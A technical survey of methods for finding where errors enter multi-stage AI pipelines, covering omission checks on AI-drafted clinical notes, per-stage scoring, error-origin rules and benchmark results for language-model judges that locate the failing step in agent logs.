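The researchers tested whether language models can find errors in notes written by AI from transcripts of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs, each consisting of a complete note and a copy with one error, and asked models to judge the notes against the transcript. Across eight ways of asking, the models ranked the flawed copy below the complete one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content (counting ties as half). When the error was an omission, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing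 would give 50%. The researchers attribute the difference to an omission leaving no text for the model to point at.

They did better by first listing the facts that the note might need and then looking for each one. Their full pipeline has four stages:

| Stage | What it does | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Reads the transcript, never the note, and lists about 39 facts | $0.087 |
| Audit | Removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest | $0.319 |
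| Check | Looks for each fact in the note | $0.030 |
| Second look | Searches again for facts that the check marked as absent | $0.014 |

The pipeline flags a note if any fact graded critical is absent. It caught only 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones, which is still better than the simple judges. It caught none of the 57 omissions where the note restated the missing fact elsewhere. On 261 notes from commercial products, it flagged 52% of those with a verified omission, but also 22% of those that an earlier review had cleared.

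The audit accounts for 71% of the $0.45 total. A two-stage version without it costs only $0.094 but lacks the severity grades that the flagging rule needs. Fox and colleagues suggest grading severity during extraction instead, but they have not tested this.

The second look costs far less but is harder to justify, because the researchers found no measurable gain from it. The best detection rate was 18.3% with it and 17.6% without it, and the score for ranking pairs was slightly worse with it. It overturned 79 of the 299 "absent" verdicts it examined, so anyone reading its output would probably think it useful. Neither that count nor the stage's cost could have shown the lack of gain, so the researchers had to score the same results with and without it.

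In an early trial, a low token count also pointed to a possible problem. The check stage answered questions about 36 facts in about 190 output tokens, without reasoning, and never used the verdict "partial". With reasoning allowed, it wrote over 1,000 reasoning tokens and did use "partial". But a simpler version that chose only between "present" and "absent" did at least as well without reasoning, at about a fifth of the cost. The low count was a good reason to read the answers, but it didn't prove that the stage was doing too little.

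The same caution applies to the hospital's checker. Like that checker, the check stage in the study never sees the transcript. It sees only the note and a list of facts. This can work because the note was not based on that list, so the list can include facts that the note omits. The hospital's drafter took the medication section from the extractor's list, so a date missing from the list would also be missing from the draft. A separate list made for the checker would help if the instructions for making it asked for planned changes.

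A cheaper alternative, at $0.046 a note, was a single prompt that told the model to list the important facts and then check them. It caught 36.9% of notes with omissions, with 6.2% false alarms, but needed a generous allowance for reasoning to do so. It also flagged a note only by giving it a low score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact, which is much more useful for finding where the fact was lost.

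### Tokens spent after the first warning

A team that monitors computation during a run might be able to intervene before the run fails. Li and colleagues measured how much computation could still be saved. They ran their system, in which an orchestrator directs a search agent and an execution agent, on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Software checked for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions, searches that found nothing new, and series of tool errors.

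Of the 165 runs, 67 failed to produce a usable answer, and 56 of those had set off at least one warning. On average, those 56 runs used 58% of their tokens after the first warning. The average was 54.5% for the easiest questions, 63.8% for the middle group and 46.8% for the hardest.

Stopping a run at its first warning isn't necessarily a good policy. The paper's counts imply that 27 runs, about a third of those with warnings, still reached a usable answer. "Usable" means only that the orchestrator marked the answer as usable. When the researchers had a model grade 30 such answers against the correct ones, 12 were right. Even so, they recommend treating a warning as a reason to change course or look more closely.

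A pilot tested this policy on ten questions from the middle group. After a loop warning, the system varied its searches, and after a warning about missing evidence, it had to open a source. Eight of the ten runs produced usable answers. In failed runs that had received a warning, the system spent 30% of its tokens after the warning, compared with 64% before the policy. Only one pilot run fell into this category, so the 30% figure provides almost no evidence about whether the policy works.

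"Wasted" can also mean different things. Li and colleagues count everything a run used if it ends without a usable result. By that measure the apixaban run wasted nothing, because the checker passed the summary. Zeng and colleagues count text that could be removed without losing useful work, and a model classified about 18% of output tokens as such text. They tested this classification by deleting repetition and padding from a model's reasoning while it worked. On a coding benchmark they removed 41% of the reasoning, and the success rate barely changed, from 89.0% to 89.5%. On a benchmark of general tool use they removed 46%, and the success rate fell from 65.0% to 62.3%.

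The two definitions can disagree completely. When Zeng and colleagues cut off network access, agents kept trying to install software they couldn't reach. Output rose, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge considered many of the retries reasonable. A monitor for hopeless runs therefore needs to check whether the run is making progress as well as whether each step makes sense.

### The stage that uses most tokens need not cause most failures

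In the hospital's run, extraction accounted for 71% of the cost and also lost the restart date, but this is a coincidence. Extraction was expensive because the notes were long, and it would have cost almost the same if it had kept the date. The checker accounted for under 8%, and a team that investigated the most expensive stages first would reach it last, although changing it might also have prevented the failure.

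Lu and colleagues measured both shares in their October 2026 study of agents looking for security flaws. They labelled each model call by its purpose, and one researcher identified what had blocked each of the 67 failed runs. They counted each failure as one unit and split it equally among the obstacles if there were several.

| Activity | Share of tokens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and understanding code | 43.1% | 28.4% |
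| Reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it | 17.3% | 40.3% |

Reading code used about two and a half times as many tokens as reasoning about the flaw, but reasoning accounted for more of the failures. A team trying to save money would therefore start with the reading, though improving the reasoning would probably do more to increase successes. The comparison is rough because the token shares cover all 200 runs, while the failure shares describe observed obstacles, which may not have caused the failures.

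The token shares also depend on how the researchers defined each activity. A review found that many calls they had labelled as reading code were really tests of a theory about the flaw, so they changed the definitions. The share for reading fell from 55.8% to 43.1% and the share for reasoning rose from 4.8% to 17.3%, while total use stayed the same. The hospital's pipeline has clearer boundaries because each stage has its own calls, but its shares could shift in the same way if engineers moved a task from one stage to another. Comparing token use before and after such a change requires both the old and new definitions of the stages.

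Cost records should also include helper models. Lu and colleagues tested four methods for making agents more efficient, some of which use a second model to prepare or compress material. One of these cut the main model's cost to 61% of its original level, but the total cost, including the second model, rose to 115% of the original. If a team uses a model to analyse failed traces, it should record that cost separately so that it doesn't inflate the cost of the stage under investigation.

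## Scoring each stage's output to see where errors enter

The simplest way to see where an error entered a run is to compare each logged output with a known right answer. Nobody has the right answers for live work in advance, so teams mostly use this method on test cases they have already solved.

### Repair, harm and error origin

Comparing the stages' scores is easiest when every stage answers the same question. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies a pipeline of this kind. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answers it after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic sees both and gives the final answer. Every answer is a single letter, so a program can score it.

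The program applies these rules to each run:

1. If the planner's answer is wrong, record a planner error.
2. If the planner was wrong and the executor right, record a repair by the executor. If the planner was right and the executor wrong, record a harm.
3. Compare the executor with the critic in the same way.
4. If the final answer is right, the run has no error origin, even if an earlier answer was wrong.
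5. If the final answer is wrong, the origin is the critic if the executor was right. If the executor was wrong but the planner was right, the origin is the executor. If both were wrong, it is the planner.

Barrak used 673 questions on programming, logic and standardised exams to test eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the way the study uses them is still instructive.

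The paper concludes that most failures originate with the planner, but it doesn't report how many failures the rule attributed to each stage. Its evidence is the number of wrong plans, many of which later stages repaired. On the exam questions, GPT-4o produced 213 wrong plans in 526 runs, but the reported accuracies imply that only about 84 of those runs failed. Later stages must have repaired at least 129 of the wrong plans.

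Executors repaired an error in 1% to 10% of cases, depending on the model, and critics in 3% to 5%. No model did harm in more than 1.9%. These seem to be percentages of all runs. The accuracies imply that later stages repaired over a fifth of the wrong plans, and the repair rates could not add up to that if they were percentages of the wrong answers received. If they are percentages of all runs, a stage that follows a strong planner will have a low repair rate even if it is good at repairing errors, because it rarely receives a wrong answer. Dividing repairs by the number of wrong answers a stage received, and harms by the number of right ones, is more informative.

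Barrak recommends using the scores to assign models to roles, with Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. That pipeline got 92.4% of the exam questions right, 99.2% of the programming questions and 83.8% of the logic questions. Gemini alone matched the first two scores and got 84.5% of the logic questions right, so the assignment didn't improve on the best single model.

### What the error-origin rule assumes

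Suppose a team runs a planner, an executor and a critic on 200 questions and gets 40 wrong final answers:

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Failures | Origin under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 26 | Planner |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Executor |
| Right or wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Critic |

The rule attributes 65% of the 40 failures to the planner, 20% to the executor and 15% to the critic. A perfect critic would have prevented all 40, because the critic gives the final answer. A perfect executor could have prevented 34 and a perfect planner 26, if the later stages kept their correct answers. A team that read only the percentages would start by improving the planner, even though a perfect planner could have prevented the fewest failures.

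*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) defines a system's sensitivity to a change at one stage as the average error rate without the change minus the average error rate with it. Making the critic perfect would cut the error rate from 20% to zero, so the sensitivity would be 20 percentage points. The paper warns that a positive figure shows only that the change reduces error, not that the stage is the unique root cause. The critic's figure also somewhat overstates its role in the failures, because a perfect final stage would prevent every failure in any pipeline, and this one would have to know the answer to every question. The team would learn more from the sensitivity to a change it could make, such as a better prompt.

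The rule's percentages depend on three assumptions. The first is that a later stage isn't to blame for missing an earlier mistake. If the critic's instructions told it to correct the executor, TraceElephant's rule about verifiers that miss mistakes would probably charge it with all 40 failures instead of six. (A team could also divide responsibility for a single failure among several components.)

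The rule also assumes that the later stages would have kept a correct answer from the planner. This assumption is fairly safe in Barrak's experiment, where the harm rates were low, but a team should check it in its own pipeline.

The third assumption is that if all three answers are wrong, the later stages inherited the planner's mistake. Suppose the right answer is C, the planner says A, and the executor changes it to B. The rule attributes the error to the planner and records neither a repair nor a harm for the executor, although the executor made a new mistake. Such changes may be common. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied models that revised answers after debating with other models or reviewing their own work. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, 53% to 94% of the changed answers were wrong, and in nearly all of these cases the earlier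 answer had been wrong too. The models were again older ones, and an answer may change by chance rather than because the model noticed a mistake. Still, a flag for "changed but still wrong" is easy to add, and it separates an executor that copies mistakes from one that replaces them with others.

### A separate test for each stage

In most pipelines the stages don't all answer the same question. The hospital's stages produce a set of notes, a medication list, a draft and a verdict, so each needs its own test:

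| Stage | Test | Result in the apixaban run |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Did it return every note that affects the medication? | Pass |
| Extractor | Does the list include every drug, its status and any planned change? | Fail |
| Drafter | Does the medication section match the list? | Pass |
| Checker | Is its verdict right, given the list and the draft? | Pass |

The drafter and the checker pass because their tests score them against the input they received. The checker would fail too if its test checked the draft for completeness against the notes. Scoring a stage against its input avoids counting an inherited error twice, but scoring it against what the patient needed can show that the stage's job is too narrow. It may therefore be worth running both tests on the checker.

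A stage that uses tools may need several tests. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a guide on hamel.dev, recommends checking the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the resulting state separately. For an agent that cancels an order, the tests would check whether it chose the cancellation tool, gave the right order number, received a successful response and actually changed the order's status before telling the customer. The guide adds that a valid call can still be wrong if the customer never approved it.

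Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, applied separate tests to five open-source systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. Such a system can have up to five stages, and the researchers counted each as faulty under its own conditions:

| Stage | What it does | When it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | Rephrases the question for searching | It adds or drops a condition, or changes the intent |
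| Embedder | Turns the question into numbers for comparison with the documents | The text it receives distorts the question |
| Retriever | Finds passages | No passage contains information needed for the answer |
| Reranker | Chooses which passages to pass on | It leaves out the needed information |
| Generator | Writes the answer | For example, it makes unsupported claims or omits something the question asked for |

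Of 1,500 ordinary runs, 551 had at least one faulty stage, and 202 of those still ended in a right answer. For example, a retriever might miss the passage that defines a common abbreviation, but the generator might still define it correctly. The same retriever would cause a failure on a question about a company's internal rules, so testing only the final answer would miss this weakness.

Among the 357 runs with wrong answers, 71% had a fault in a stage before the generator. The counts imply that eight wrong answers came from runs in which every stage passed its test. In those runs, either the tests missed a fault or the fault lay in what one stage handed to the next.

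These labels are less certain than a comparison of letters. Two language models assigned them, given the right answers and supporting passages, and a third model settled disagreements in 367 of the 1,500 runs.

The researchers also introduced faults deliberately. When they corrupted the text going to the embedder, the final answer was wrong in only 19 of 150 runs. When they removed the passages containing the evidence, it was wrong in 49 of the 50 runs where the judges confirmed a retriever fault. The embedder comes before the retriever, yet its faults caused wrong answers much less often. This differs from the advice in the hamel.dev guide to multi-step workflows, a reasonable starting point, that improving early stages has more impact because errors cascade. The difference partly reflects the faults chosen, since misspelling a name is milder than removing all the evidence. A team should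 therefore count how often each stage's faults lead to a wrong result, as well as how often they occur.

### Tables of the last good and first bad stage

A team that tests every stage can summarise many failed runs in a table that the guide on agentic workflows calls a transition failure matrix. Each row is the last stage that worked, each column is the first that failed, and each cell gives the number of runs with that combination. In the guide's example, 12 failures occur between writing a database query and executing it, and two between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry.

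In a pipeline with a fixed order, the last good stage is always the one just before the first bad one, so a simple count for each stage gives the same information. The table becomes useful when runs can take different routes. Suppose the hospital adds a summariser that shortens long notes before extraction, and half of the patients have notes long enough to need it. An invented table of 32 failures might look like this:

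| Last good stage | First bad: summariser | First bad: extractor | First bad: drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 3 | 4 | – |
| Summariser | – | 19 | – |
| Extractor | – | – | 6 |

Of the 23 extraction failures in the table, 19 came after the summariser, although only half of the patients took that route. A count by stage would hide this pattern and suggest improving the extractor. The summaries passed their own test, but their format may be causing extraction errors, or the test may be too lenient. Long notes might also be harder to extract from. The team would have to read some of those 19 runs to find out.

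Similarly, in the guide's database example, a query that fails when the software executes it may itself be wrong, even though the stage that wrote it passed its test. A cell in the table shows where the tests first detected a fault, so a team that tightens a test should expect some failures to move to an earlier column.

### SETA: scoring components without right answers

Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, describe a method for teams without correct answers to compare outputs against. It runs the system on an input, then on a version of that input altered in a way that shouldn't matter. Each component has a specification of what must stay the same between the two runs.

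The researchers' main example is a rail inspection system, in which a detector finds objects in photographs and passes some of them, such as speed signs, to classifiers that read them. They altered the photographs with effects such as fog, snow and blur. Under its specification, the detector may miss objects in the altered photograph but may not find new ones. The objects it still finds must keep their labels and almost the same positions. A classifier must give the same label as it gave for the original.

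If any component breaks its specification, the test counts as a system failure. The method then calculates two figures for each component i:

```
FC_i    = failed tests in which component i broke its specification
          / all failed tests

alpha_i = FC_i / sum of FC over all components
```

Suppose 100 tests fail, the detector breaks its specification in 80 of them, and a sign classifier does so in 40. Their failure contributions (FC) are 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to more than 1 because both components sometimes fail in the same test. Dividing each by 1.2 gives attribution scores (alpha) of about 0.67 and 0.33. The full algorithm also penalizes a component that runs on only one of the two versions.

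In the rail system, the detector had the highest score under all ten effects the researchers list. The sizes of the scores are hard to interpret, though, because the formula says they should add up to 1 for each effect, but they add up to 0.85 for fog and 0.25 for one kind of noise. The detector also has more chances to fail, because it runs on every photograph, while a classifier runs only when the detector finds a suitable object.

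Even when calculated correctly, the scores are correlations, as Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge. If fog shifts the detector's outline of a sign, the classifier may misread the sign because it received a worse picture, and both components are then counted as failing. "Failure" also has a broader meaning than usual here, because it includes cases where a component breaks its specification but the system produces no harmful result.

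The most serious limitation is that the method compares a component with itself, so it can miss errors the component makes consistently. An extractor that always drops restart dates would produce "apixaban: held" before and after the hospital shuffled the order of the notes, and it would pass. To catch this fault, the specification would have to require that the list change when a tester adds "Restart on day 3" to a note. Somebody has to think of that test first, and a team that had thought of it would probably have mentioned planned changes in the prompt as well.

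### Why format checks cannot replace stage scores

Many pipelines automatically check that every intermediate output has the required fields and that the next program can read it. These checks are easy to run and need no right answers, but they cover only format, so a team that uses the pass rate to measure each stage's quality can miss errors in the content.

*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested what happens to format when the evidence gets worse. Evidence-State Reliability is Rahman's term for whether the evidence reaching a stage is complete, grounded, consistent and usable enough for that stage's job. The August study used four versions of 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies. One version had clean evidence, one was compressed so that details were lost, one had parts missing, and one had conflicting information added.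 A pipeline running on GLM-5.2 made a decision on each version, audited the decision and then handled escalation, for a total of 720 planned calls.

| Evidence | Valid format: decision | Valid format: audit | Valid format: escalation | Success at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | 42–52% |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0% |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | 0% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | 0% |

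A dashboard that tracked only format would have shown the pipeline improving as its evidence got worse. All 141 of the audit stage's well-formed outputs on degraded evidence reported the degradation, although six also carried a flag for false assurance. But none of the 112 well-formed escalation outputs recovered from the degradation. A team should therefore score detection and recovery separately, because a stage can detect that evidence is missing without being able to fetch it.

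The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. An output counted as successful only if its format was valid and the model itself had judged the case valid, and no person checked those judgements. A stage that correctly reported inadequate evidence would therefore count as a failure. The format results also had an unusually low baseline, with about half of the outputs on clean evidence malformed. The gains with parts missing could be chance, and the study is a single run of one model. It shows only that the two measures can move in opposite directions, not that poor evidence generally improves format.

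Even without this experiment, there is good reason not to rely on format checks. They examine only the output, so they can't tell whether a medication list matches the notes. "Apixaban: held" is well formed even if the notes also give a restart date. The hospital could add a required field for planned changes, which might help the extractor find them, but the format check would accept "none" in that field whether or not the notes gave a restart date.

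## Using language models to find the failing step in a log

Scoring each stage works only if somebody can write a test for it. That is hard for agents that choose their own steps. If one run takes 12 steps and the next takes 50, nobody can say in advance what step 9 should contain. A common alternative is to give the log of a failed run to a language model, which researchers call a judge, and ask which step went wrong. The judge only reads the log and doesn't rerun any of the pipeline.

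### Three ways of reading a log

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures on Who&When's 184 failed runs, which came from 127 systems.

- **Whole log:** the judge receives the task and the complete log, and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each time it answers whether a mistake has occurred, and the first "yes" ends the search.
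- **Halving:** the judge says which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step remains.

The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, averaged over the benchmark's two parts and over tests with and without the task's correct answer. Naming the agent is easier because an agent usually acts many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can pick the wrong step and still pick the right agent.

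A judge that reads the whole log has the run's outcome as context, but it has to evaluate dozens of steps at once and can miss a small omission. In a long log, it may also wrongly identify a plausible early step as the root cause.

Going step by step focuses the judge's attention, but the judge can't see a step's consequences when judging it. It may stop at a slip that a later step would have repaired, or miss the mistake altogether. In the apixaban run, a judge that didn't know the medication list should include planned changes would accept the list, the draft and the checker's verdict, and report no mistake. The software around the judge can also fail. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, ran Who&When's published step-by-step code with a small model on the benchmark's shorter runs. This setup found the right step in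 4% of them, compared with a reported 25.5%. The code recorded a mistake only if the model's answer began with a fixed phrase, and the model often used another format or flagged nothing.

Halving needs few calls, but the judge can't go back after a wrong choice. A 50-step log takes about six choices. If each choice has a 90% chance of being right, the judge will reach the right step about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The hospital's judge might choose the half with the drafter and checker because the checker approved the summary. It would then never look at the extractor again.

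### CHIEF and AgenTracer

Later methods give the judge more structure or train it for the job. CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, turns the log into a graph before looking for a culprit:

1. A model divides the run into subtasks, places the agents and their steps under them, and records which results fed into which later steps.
2. For each subtask, the model writes a description of what a correct result would have looked like. The method works backwards from the failure and discards the parts of the graph that meet their descriptions.
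3. For the remaining steps, the model considers whether a correction would have prevented the failure, and whether an earlier step already explains the error.

In the hospital's run, the graph would show that the draft's medication section came from the extractor's list, so CHIEF would probably not blame the drafter for a gap inherited from that list. The weak point is the second step. If the model described a correct list as "every drug and its current status", the extractor's list would pass and the search would move on. CHIEF also works only from the log, so it reasons about corrections without testing them in a new run.

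RAFFLES, another structured method, has one model propose a fault and others criticise the proposal before it settles on an answer.

*AgenTracer* trains a small model instead. The obstacle is that people label failed runs slowly, so the researchers generated labels automatically:

1. They took failed runs, corrected a step, and let the run continue. If the run then succeeded, the corrected step could serve as the label.
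2. They took successful runs and inserted a fault at a known step. If the run then failed, they knew where the fault was.
3. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on the labelled failures by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct diagnoses.
4. Given a new log, the trained model writes out its reasoning and names a step.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that the training started from the open model Qwen3-8B and used about 2,500 failed runs. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

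### Accuracy in late 2026

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the same data in October. Its own method feeds the log through an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, records the model's internal activity at each step, and trains a small network to score the steps, rather than prompting a model for a judgment. The table shows how often each method ranked the failing step first. Who&When has two parts: 126 short runs by automatically assembled teams, averaging about 9 steps, and 58 long runs by a hand-built team, averaging about 52.

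| Method | Who&When, short runs | Who&When, long runs | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32% | 19% | 64% |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40% | 24% | – |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

Su, Zhang and colleagues tested five other recent models with high reasoning effort in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (2026). Qwen3.8-Max found the failing step in 72% of runs in Who&When Pro, but in only 12% of Who&When's long runs and 11% of its short ones. It found the failing step in 32% of runs in TraceElephant, whose logs include the agents' inputs.

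Long runs remain difficult for other models too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On software engineering runs, GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 21.9% of cases and came within three steps in 48.7%. The two large open models identified the exact step in 17.9% and 19.1% of cases.

None of these tests used the strongest models available in December 2026. Those models may well do better, but more capable models don't reliably do better at this task. When Jin and colleagues built ReCast on models of three sizes, the largest gave the best results on Who&When, the smallest on one part of TraceElephant, and the middle one on the other part.

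The high scores on *Who&When Pro* were measured on a different kind of failure. *Who&When Pro* creates its 12,326 failed runs by replaying successful runs up to some point and then injecting an error. This makes it clear which step caused the failure, but the injected error can leave traces that natural mistakes don't.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such marks in two of the benchmark's systems. They trained a simple word-counting classifier that scored each step on its own, so it couldn't check a claim against what had happened earlier. Using only the agents' written reasoning, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of the other. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read whole runs of the first system and scored between 56% and 59%.

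That system's logs also contained a simpler clue to the failing step. In 310 of the 311 runs, the steps after the injected error had no written reasoning from the agent. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored nearly 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to those steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most nine.

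A third benchmark, AFTraj, contains both injected and natural errors. A classifier that saw one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. The classifier found 66% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. GPT-4.1 would therefore be a much better judge of real failures, despite the equal overall scores.

ReCast's 91% may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar pipeline, because Jin and colleagues trained that version on other runs from Who&When Pro. For the original Who&When, they trained it on a separate collection, so its 33% and 45% are a better guide.

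### Rules that never read the log

Naagarajan and Streif asked how well a rule could find the failing step without reading the log's content. They used agents that serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop, where success depends on the final state of a database. A program can replay each run and check, at each point, whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. If one of the agent's actions made that impossible, that action is the decisive step. Otherwise, the agent left the job unfinished, and by convention the label goes to the point where it stopped.

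In the main collection, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11%), including 36% of the airline failures and 2% of the shop failures. All the other labels were assigned by convention to a step at or near the end of the run.

A rule that always names the last step can do very well on such labels. It was right in 96% of Llama-3.1-8B's failed shop runs, 88% of that model's airline runs, and 67% of a larger Llama's airline runs. The paper's headline range of 67% to 96% comes from these three results. The rule was right in only 41% of the airline runs by Gemma and 15% of those by Qwen. On the 38 failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the best rule of this kind scored 44%, and a random guess would have scored 43%.

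The judges were less accurate by comparison, partly because they were using a different definition of the failing step from the one behind the labels. In the larger Llama's runs of six steps or more, GPT-4o picked one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases, apparently looking for an early root cause. When the researchers told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that the label for an unfinished job was the point of giving up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another. A judge's prompt should therefore define "the failing step."

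The 11% figure also depends on how the decisive step is defined. The replay test identifies the point after which the failure could no longer be prevented, while Who&When identifies the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented it. After the extractor dropped the restart date, anyone who read the notes could have restored it before the patient went home, so the replay test would not mark extraction as decisive. Yet correcting the list at that step would probably have prevented the failure. The other 89% of failures may therefore still have causes worth finding.

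Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's gain over the best rule that ignores content:

```
positional lift = accuracy of the method
                  - accuracy of the best position-only rule
```

Each baseline rule always names the same position in the log, either the first, the middle or the last step. Suppose a benchmark has 200 failed runs, and the last step is the labelled one in 120 of them. A judge that is right in 130 runs has an accuracy of 65%, but its lift over always naming the last step is only 5 percentage points (65 − 60). On a second benchmark of 200 runs, the last step is the labelled one in 20, and another judge is right in 70. Its accuracy is 35%, and its lift is 25 points (35 − 10). The second judge has shown far more ability to read a log, despite its lower accuracy.

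To avoid choosing the rule on the same runs that test it, the researchers also pick the best one on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, many times over. A small positive lift can still be luck, so they calculate an interval around it as well. For published results on Who&When, they found:

| Method | Runs | Accuracy | Lift, in points | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
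| RAFFLES | Short | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, without the task's answer | Short | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best original Who&When result | Short | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
| CHIEF | Long | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Long | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Long | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| Best original Who&When result | Long | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

The specialised methods therefore do extract some useful information from the logs, though the intervals are wide because there are only 58 long runs. CHIEF's interval spans about 2 to 31 points. A position-only rule can also score higher than the three in the formula. On the short runs, always naming the second step scores 26%, slightly above the best original result but well below RAFFLES and AgenTracer.

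Several newer models also do no better than the rule of always naming the last step, which is right in 12.1% of Who&When's long runs. The five models that Su and colleagues tested directly scored between 3.4% and 12.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna did somewhat better than the rule, scoring 18% to 19% in Jin and colleagues' tests.

### Whether a failure has one responsible step

A low score can mean that the judge is poor or that the label is debatable. The specialists in the study by In and colleagues, for example, rarely all marked the same step. Naagarajan and Streif cite In and colleagues and *Who&When Pro* among the studies arguing that single-step labels are often ill-posed, meaning that the question of which step failed has no unique answer.

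Many failed runs contain several errors. In TRAIL, a collection of agent logs with human annotations, 81% of 143 logs have more than one marked error, and the average is four. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* reports an average of 2.6 distinct kinds of failure in each failed run by Gemini 3 Flash, and 5.3 for an open model, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these failures probably caused others, and the article says Gemini's runs typically fail through one isolated error. A log therefore usually contains several steps that could be blamed, some of which may not have been necessary for the failure.

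Judges also disagree with one another. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gave several models 57 runs, of which 47 had failed and 10 had succeeded. The three main judges named the same step in only three runs. Even the two most similar models, GPT-5.5 and o3, named the same step in only 21. Allowing a difference of three steps raised that only to 24, so when these two disagreed, they usually pointed to quite different parts of the run.

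People agree more when the question is broader. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures in a software engineering benchmark into categories, such as whether the agent or a defective task was at fault. Their agreement was 0.929, measured by Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic on which 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2 Codex, which could run code and tests while investigating, reached 0.833. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task. An investigator who mainly needs to know which team should look at a failure may therefore get a dependable answer even if people disagree about which step failed.

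Benchmark designers can handle ambiguity about which step failed by adopting a convention, such as choosing the earliest error, by accepting several answers, or by injecting the error themselves. A convention makes scoring simple but marks some reasonable answers wrong. Accepting several answers is fairer, but a judge can then improve its score by naming more steps. Injecting the error gives an undisputed label, but the failure is artificial. A builder comparing published scores needs to know which method each benchmark uses.

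### The cost of a verdict

The three reading procedures differ greatly in how much text they process. Take an invented log of 50 steps with 440 tokens each, or 22,000 tokens in all:

| Procedure | Input tokens |
|---|---|
| Whole log, once | 22,000 |
| Halving | About 44,000 |
| Step by step, stopping at step 25 | 143,000 |
| Step by step, to the end | 561,000 |

Halving uses about twice as many tokens as one reading because each round processes half as much text as the one before. Going step by step uses so many because the judge rereads everything before each new step. Most of that input is eligible for a provider's lower cached price, so the difference in price is usually smaller than the difference in tokens. Methods that re-run the system from a suspected step also add the cost of running the agents again.

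Su and colleagues report that one pass over all 184 runs in Who&When cost $3.55 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, or about 2 cents a run. A pass with Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model that they had trained together with the software around it, cost $0.16, or less than a tenth of a cent a run. On the long runs, the smaller model identified the right agent in 68% of cases and the right step in 29%, compared with 60% and 12% for the larger model.

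At these prices, a hospital investigating a single discharge summary has little reason to choose a procedure by its cost, because an hour of a pharmacist's time spent on the wrong stage would cost far more than having several models read the log several times. Cost matters more to a team that wants to find the failing step in every failed run of a busy service.

### Turning a verdict into a list of suspects

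A judge is most useful after somebody has established that the run failed. Asked to find a mistake, a judge may find one in a perfectly good run. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the GPT-6 judges marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. GPT-5.5 and o3 had the opposite fault, and reported no mistake in 11 and 13 of the 47 failed ones. (Judges also tend to blame someone for accidents that were nobody's fault.)

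Searching for failures among ordinary runs is harder still because most runs succeed. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares each run with earlier successful ones. It catches 63% of bad runs at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If 50 of 1,000 runs are bad, it flags about 32 of them along with 95 good ones, so about three out of four alarms are false. The researchers recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people review first, and keeping its alerts in the audit trail so that nobody can quietly discard them.

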